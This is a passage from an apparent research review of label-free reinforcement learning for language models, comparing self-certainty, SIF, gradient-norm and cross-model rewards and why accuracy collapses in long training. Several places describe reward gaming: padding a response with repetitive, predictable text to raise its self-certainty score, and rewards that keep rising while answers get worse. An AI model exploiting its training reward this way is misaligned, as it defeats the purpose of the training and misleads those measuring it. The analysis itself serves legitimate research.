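4. Compare the responses in pairs. One beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows.
5. Give a reward of 1 to each response that beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 to the rest.
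6. Skip the question if all the rewards are equal. Otherwise, standardize them and update the model as in GRPO.

With eight eligible responses, a response has to beat six of the other seven to win, and at most two can do that. If none does, the question doesn't update the model, whereas with ordinary self-certainty almost every question does.

A model could still exploit this reward by adding a long stretch of repeated text that is more predictable than anything else in the response. The last window would still hold the same 100 least certain tokens, but the other nine would move to more certain ones, so the padded response would score higher than the original. The 550-token minimum only blocks the opposite exploit, a very short and predictable response.

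### Rewarding the most or the least certain tokens

SIF's design came from a simpler experiment that ranked tokens by certainty and rewarded the average self-certainty of only one band. Rewarding the most certain tenth of tokens gave fast early gains but a large fall later. Rewarding a middle band led to a high peak. Rewarding the least certain tenth kept more of the early gain, and validation accuracy ended at about 60%.

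This result counts against the explanation based on transitional words. Models tend to be uncertain where they write words such as "wait" and "suppose", so rewarding certainty at the least certain positions should suppress those words most directly. If losing them caused the decline, rewarding this band should have done the most damage. However, the team didn't count the words in these runs, so we don't know whether they became rarer. The late fall with the top band may have a different cause, because a model can raise the average certainty of its most certain tokens by adding filler.

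Self-certainty training can also leave plenty of checking in a response. One sample problem is to find the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The proper divisors of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220, and those of 220 add up to 284. After 20 training steps, one model solved this in 2,691 tokens. After 115 steps, it used 3,641 tokens, wrote "wait" and "let me confirm", and went through the multiples of 71 more than once. These checks failed to catch that it had left 142 off its list, although it had already worked out that 284 divided by 2 is 142, and it continued with 78 instead of 220. Its average self-certainty had risen from 93.7 to 101.6. This is only one response.

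### Comparison with labelled rewards

The main experiment trained three models on MATH for 115 steps of 64 problems each. These are their average scores on 12 tests of mathematics and science:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.68 | 24.02 | 39.18 |
| Self-certainty, best checkpoint | 24.91 | 34.48 | 43.46 |
| Majority vote, best checkpoint | 27.07 | 35.56 | 43.72 |
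| SIF, final checkpoint | 26.17 | 39.19 | 45.29 |
| SIF, best checkpoint | 26.89 | 39.09 | 46.61 |
| Labelled reward, best checkpoint | 27.55 | 36.09 | 43.81 |

Self-certainty produced about 8% of the labelled reward's gain on the Llama model, 87% on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 92% on Qwen3-1.7B. Even these figures overstate self-certainty's gains, because the team picked the best checkpoint by accuracy on the MATH test problems, which include MATH500. Repeating that procedure would require correct answers. SIF's final checkpoint doesn't depend on this selection.

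For Llama, SIF's final checkpoint achieved about half the labelled gain. The clearest improvement was on GSM8K, whose questions are separate from the training data. SIF raised the score from 72.9% to 78.2%, more than three standard errors by the rough formula used earlier, while the score with self-certainty was 72.3%. Both rewards use the same token probabilities and the model started with the same entropy, so the difference must come from how the rewards use those probabilities. The team didn't train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that got worse in *No Free Lunch*, so the result may not carry over to it.

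The 87% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B should be read differently. About a third of the average gain from either reward comes from GSM8K, where the score rose from 33% to between 76% and 78%. Before training, this model often loops or fails to finish, as its earlier results showed, and almost any reward seems to fix that. The labelled run also looks weak. It reached 67.8% on MATH500, whereas Wang, Yang and colleagues had brought the same model to 73.6% with labelled rewards on only 1,209 problems, although the two tests used different settings. If the labelled run was weak, the 87% overstates self-certainty's share, and the weakness would help explain how SIF could beat that run.

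Qwen3-1.7B is again very probably the tuned version, since it scored 88.1% on GSM8K before training. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured 45.2% for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in *Two is better than one*. So a tuned model can gain substantially even from plain self-certainty, at least at its best checkpoint. Scores rose on seven tests, including by 13.9 points on AMC23 and 11.5 on OlympiadBench, but fell on five. On GSM8K, self-certainty lowered the score to 82.9% and SIF's final checkpoint scored 83.6%, while the labelled reward kept it at 88.2%.

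The 3,072-token limit on responses could again be the reason. Harder problems need longer responses, so finishing sooner helps most on them. It helps little on GSM8K, where any damage to the reasoning therefore shows in the results.

### Where self-certainty training ends

Accuracy declined on all three models as self-certainty training continued, but by different amounts. On Qwen3-1.7B, validation accuracy fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 and policy entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028 nats. The paper also reports that accuracy fell to zero on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

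The cap on response length may explain some of that fall. The response about the divisors of 284 comes from the end of a collapsed run, yet it is readable and reaches an answer after 3,641 tokens. Training capped responses at 3,072 tokens, and if validation did too, this response would have scored zero even if its answer was right.

Joarder and colleagues repeated self-certainty training on four base models and found similar falls in three of them. The table gives MATH500 scores with greedy decoding. The fourth column shows scores for their own method, described below.

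| Base model | Self-certainty, peak | Self-certainty, end | Two rewards with KL-Cov, end | Labelled reward, end | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.4 (step 60) | 0.0 | 50.6 | 56.0 | 340 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.2 (step 40) | 0.8 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 340 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 (step 20) | 0.0 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 240 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 62.6 (step 40) | 51.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 200 |

Zhang and colleagues found that scores peak early and that a larger model doesn't delay the decline. They sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B to every MATH500 problem, and from step 120 none was correct. Qwen3-1.7B-Base declined more slowly. At step 200, it was slightly below its starting score on MATH500 but still 16 points above its starting score on GSM8K.

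The SIF paper has a small constructed example of how one reward can cause both the rise and the fall. A response has two tokens, and the first chooses between three branches. Branch B is wrong and has a probability of 0.80, branch C is right and has 0.19, and branch W is wrong and has 0.01. The model is least confident after B, more confident after C and most confident after W. Training on self-certainty then changes the probabilities to

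$$p_\theta(b)=\frac{p_0(b)\,e^{d_b\theta}}{\sum_{b'}p_0(b')\,e^{d_{b'}\theta}},\qquad d_B=0,\quad d_C=1,\quad d_W=2$$

where $p_0$ is the starting probability and $\theta$ grows as training continues. Greedy decoding picks B until $\theta$ reaches 1.44, then C until 2.94, and W from then on. Accuracy goes from zero to one and back to zero, and average self-certainty keeps rising throughout the decline in the probability of a correct response.

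Training may rarely change the model's greedy answer to any one problem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using the log-probability reward. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original answer.

### Rewards that delay the fall

Joarder and colleagues added a second reward, the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer. They also gave a small reward for boxing the answer, so the method isn't purely internal. They standardized self-certainty and the answer rewards separately before averaging them, so that neither would dominate because of its scale. Finally, they applied KL-Cov, which penalizes changes to the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

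On Qwen2.5-1.5B, these choices hardly affected the peak score. The best GSM8K score was 72.9% with self-certainty, 75.0% with answer agreement, 73.2% with both, and 73.0% with both plus KL-Cov. Training with a labelled reward reached 74.9%. This fits the idea that the early gain comes from a limited number of faults that any of these rewards can fix.

The choices affected how long the gain lasted. With self-certainty alone, GSM8K accuracy dropped to 22.4% by step 160. Adding KL-Cov raised that to 46.2%, but accuracy still fell below 1% after step 200. With both rewards but no KL-Cov, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The full method still scored 64.9% at step 340.

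Training on answer agreement alone also collapsed, from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140, but entropy and response length rose during the collapse. A collapse therefore doesn't require falling entropy, although entropy does fall in the collapse that self-certainty causes.

The full method may only have delayed the collapse past the end of the run. Its GSM8K score fell 8.1 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for the labelled reward. He and colleagues combined the most stable settings they could find for majority voting, and their run still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly 68,000 problems (four passes through a set of about 17,000). Joarder and colleagues covered at most 43,000 problems in total. They describe their result as resistance to collapse and report one run per setting. They also trained only base models, so their results don't show whether the method helps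 instruction-tuned ones.

SIF slowed the decline on tuned models without stopping it. With training batches of 512 responses, accuracy under SIF fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end, while accuracy under self-certainty fell from 68.6% to 24.6%. Training on fewer responses doesn't explain the slower decline. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses in self-certainty training on Qwen3-1.7B delayed peak accuracy from step 20 to step 30, but accuracy still ended at 15.1%.

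It is less clear which part of SIF matters. One control, Top-2, gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty. Its score peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. In a separate 40-step experiment, the team removed the windows from SIF and compared response averages instead. With eight responses per question, this is exactly the Top-2 reward, because only the top two responses can beat six others. It scored 46.8% on average, 0.5 points below full SIF. The same reward can therefore score almost as well as SIF after 40 steps and fall to 6.1% over 115 steps, although the two experiments also used different training questions.

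### A reward based on gradients

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, moved away from confidence scores. Their method, Vigor, calculates how strongly the model's parameters would change if it trained on each of its own responses, and prefers responses that would change them least:

$$S(x,y)=-\sqrt{|y|}\;\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)\big\|_2$$

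Here $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token. Long responses tend to have smaller average gradients, and the square root of the length corrects for this. Without this correction, Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K score after training was 0.08%, compared with 81.8% for the full method. Vigor then ranks the responses to each question and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to 1.

The reward worked well on base models. Over 198 steps on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy held steady with this reward but declined with self-certainty training. However, the ranking quickly became less informative. On Qwen2.5-3B, the top-ranked responses were right 17.8 percentage points more often than the bottom-ranked ones at step 10, but only 8.9 points more often at step 20. Because the rewards always cover the same range, training still pushed just as strongly towards the top-ranked response.

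Wen and colleagues didn't test tuned models. In the SIF comparison, Vigor raised Qwen3-1.7B's average from 39.18% to 41.90% but lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's from 24.68% to 21.60%, even at its best checkpoint. Eleven of the Llama model's 12 scores fell. The SIF team used a higher learning rate and a weaker drift penalty than Wen and colleagues, which may have contributed to the drop, but the result still shows that a reward that is stable on base models can harm a tuned one.

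### A reward from another model

The reward in cross-model entropy comes from outside the model being trained. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second, frozen model to score how probable each response is. Averaged over responses, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[-\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\phi)+H(\pi_\theta)$$

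where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model and $H(\pi_\theta)$ is the trained model's entropy over whole responses. The first term pulls the trained model towards the second one. The last term still pushes its entropy down, so the method hasn't left entropy minimization behind completely.

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models to follow general requests and had two other language models judge the responses to 805 prompts. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct won 53.3% of comparisons with its original version, counting a tie as half a win, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct won 52.5%. With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so both gains are small and uncertain. The corresponding figures for RENT, the token-entropy method, are 50.5% and 51.7%, but these need confirming because Gorbett and Shirazi say in their limitations section that they did not run RENT directly.

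These results suggest that tuned models can avoid losses on open-ended requests, but they don't show where the gains stop. Gorbett and Shirazi didn't test long training, and they warn that the trained model could drift towards the second model's style or most likely responses.

### Finding the stopping point without labels

The training reward can't show when to stop a run, because self-certainty keeps rising while accuracy falls. Response length and entropy also need no labels, and they do change during a collapse. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on self-certainty, GSM8K accuracy peaked at step 40. By step 60, training had cut responses from about 990 tokens to 100 and entropy from 2.4 nats to 0.08. Someone monitoring either number could have stopped the run before most of the accuracy loss.

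However, the warning signs differ between runs. Responses became longer when Wen et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B with self-certainty. In experiments by He et al., token-entropy and log-probability rewards led to repetition, while rewarding the raw probability of the whole response made responses too short. A rule would have to detect both increases and decreases in length, and someone would need to choose its thresholds. The SIF team tried excluding responses whose self-certainty, variance or entropy passed a fixed threshold. They took the thresholds from the point where accuracy started to fall in an earlier run, and finding that point again required correct answers. Final accuracy was between 61.4% and 65.6%, compared with 62.7% without any threshold and 72.7% with SIF.

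Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data Approximates More*, propose a measure of the reasoning itself. After each step, they calculate the probability the model assigns to its eventual answer, then average the increases. In a review by four experts, poorly supported reasoning was concentrated among responses with low values, but high values didn't guarantee good reasoning. A falling average could therefore serve as a warning. However, Ma and colleagues use the measure to weight training updates alongside a small set of labelled examples, not to decide when to stop training.

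A simpler rule is to fix the number of steps in advance. The SIF team did this, training two models for 80 steps without using labels to choose the checkpoint. The average score across seven tests rose by 13.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 6.3 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled reasoning model. But both models had trained directly on the questions from those tests, and their responses were again limited to 3,072 tokens. The right number of steps also depends on the reward, since plain self-certainty had reached zero by step 80 on Qwen3-1.7B.

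None of these signals would clearly have helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in the study by Zhang and colleagues. The model had already lost 3.9 points on GSM8K at the first check, long before any collapse. The best stopping point may have been before training began, and finding that out requires detecting a small loss of accuracy.
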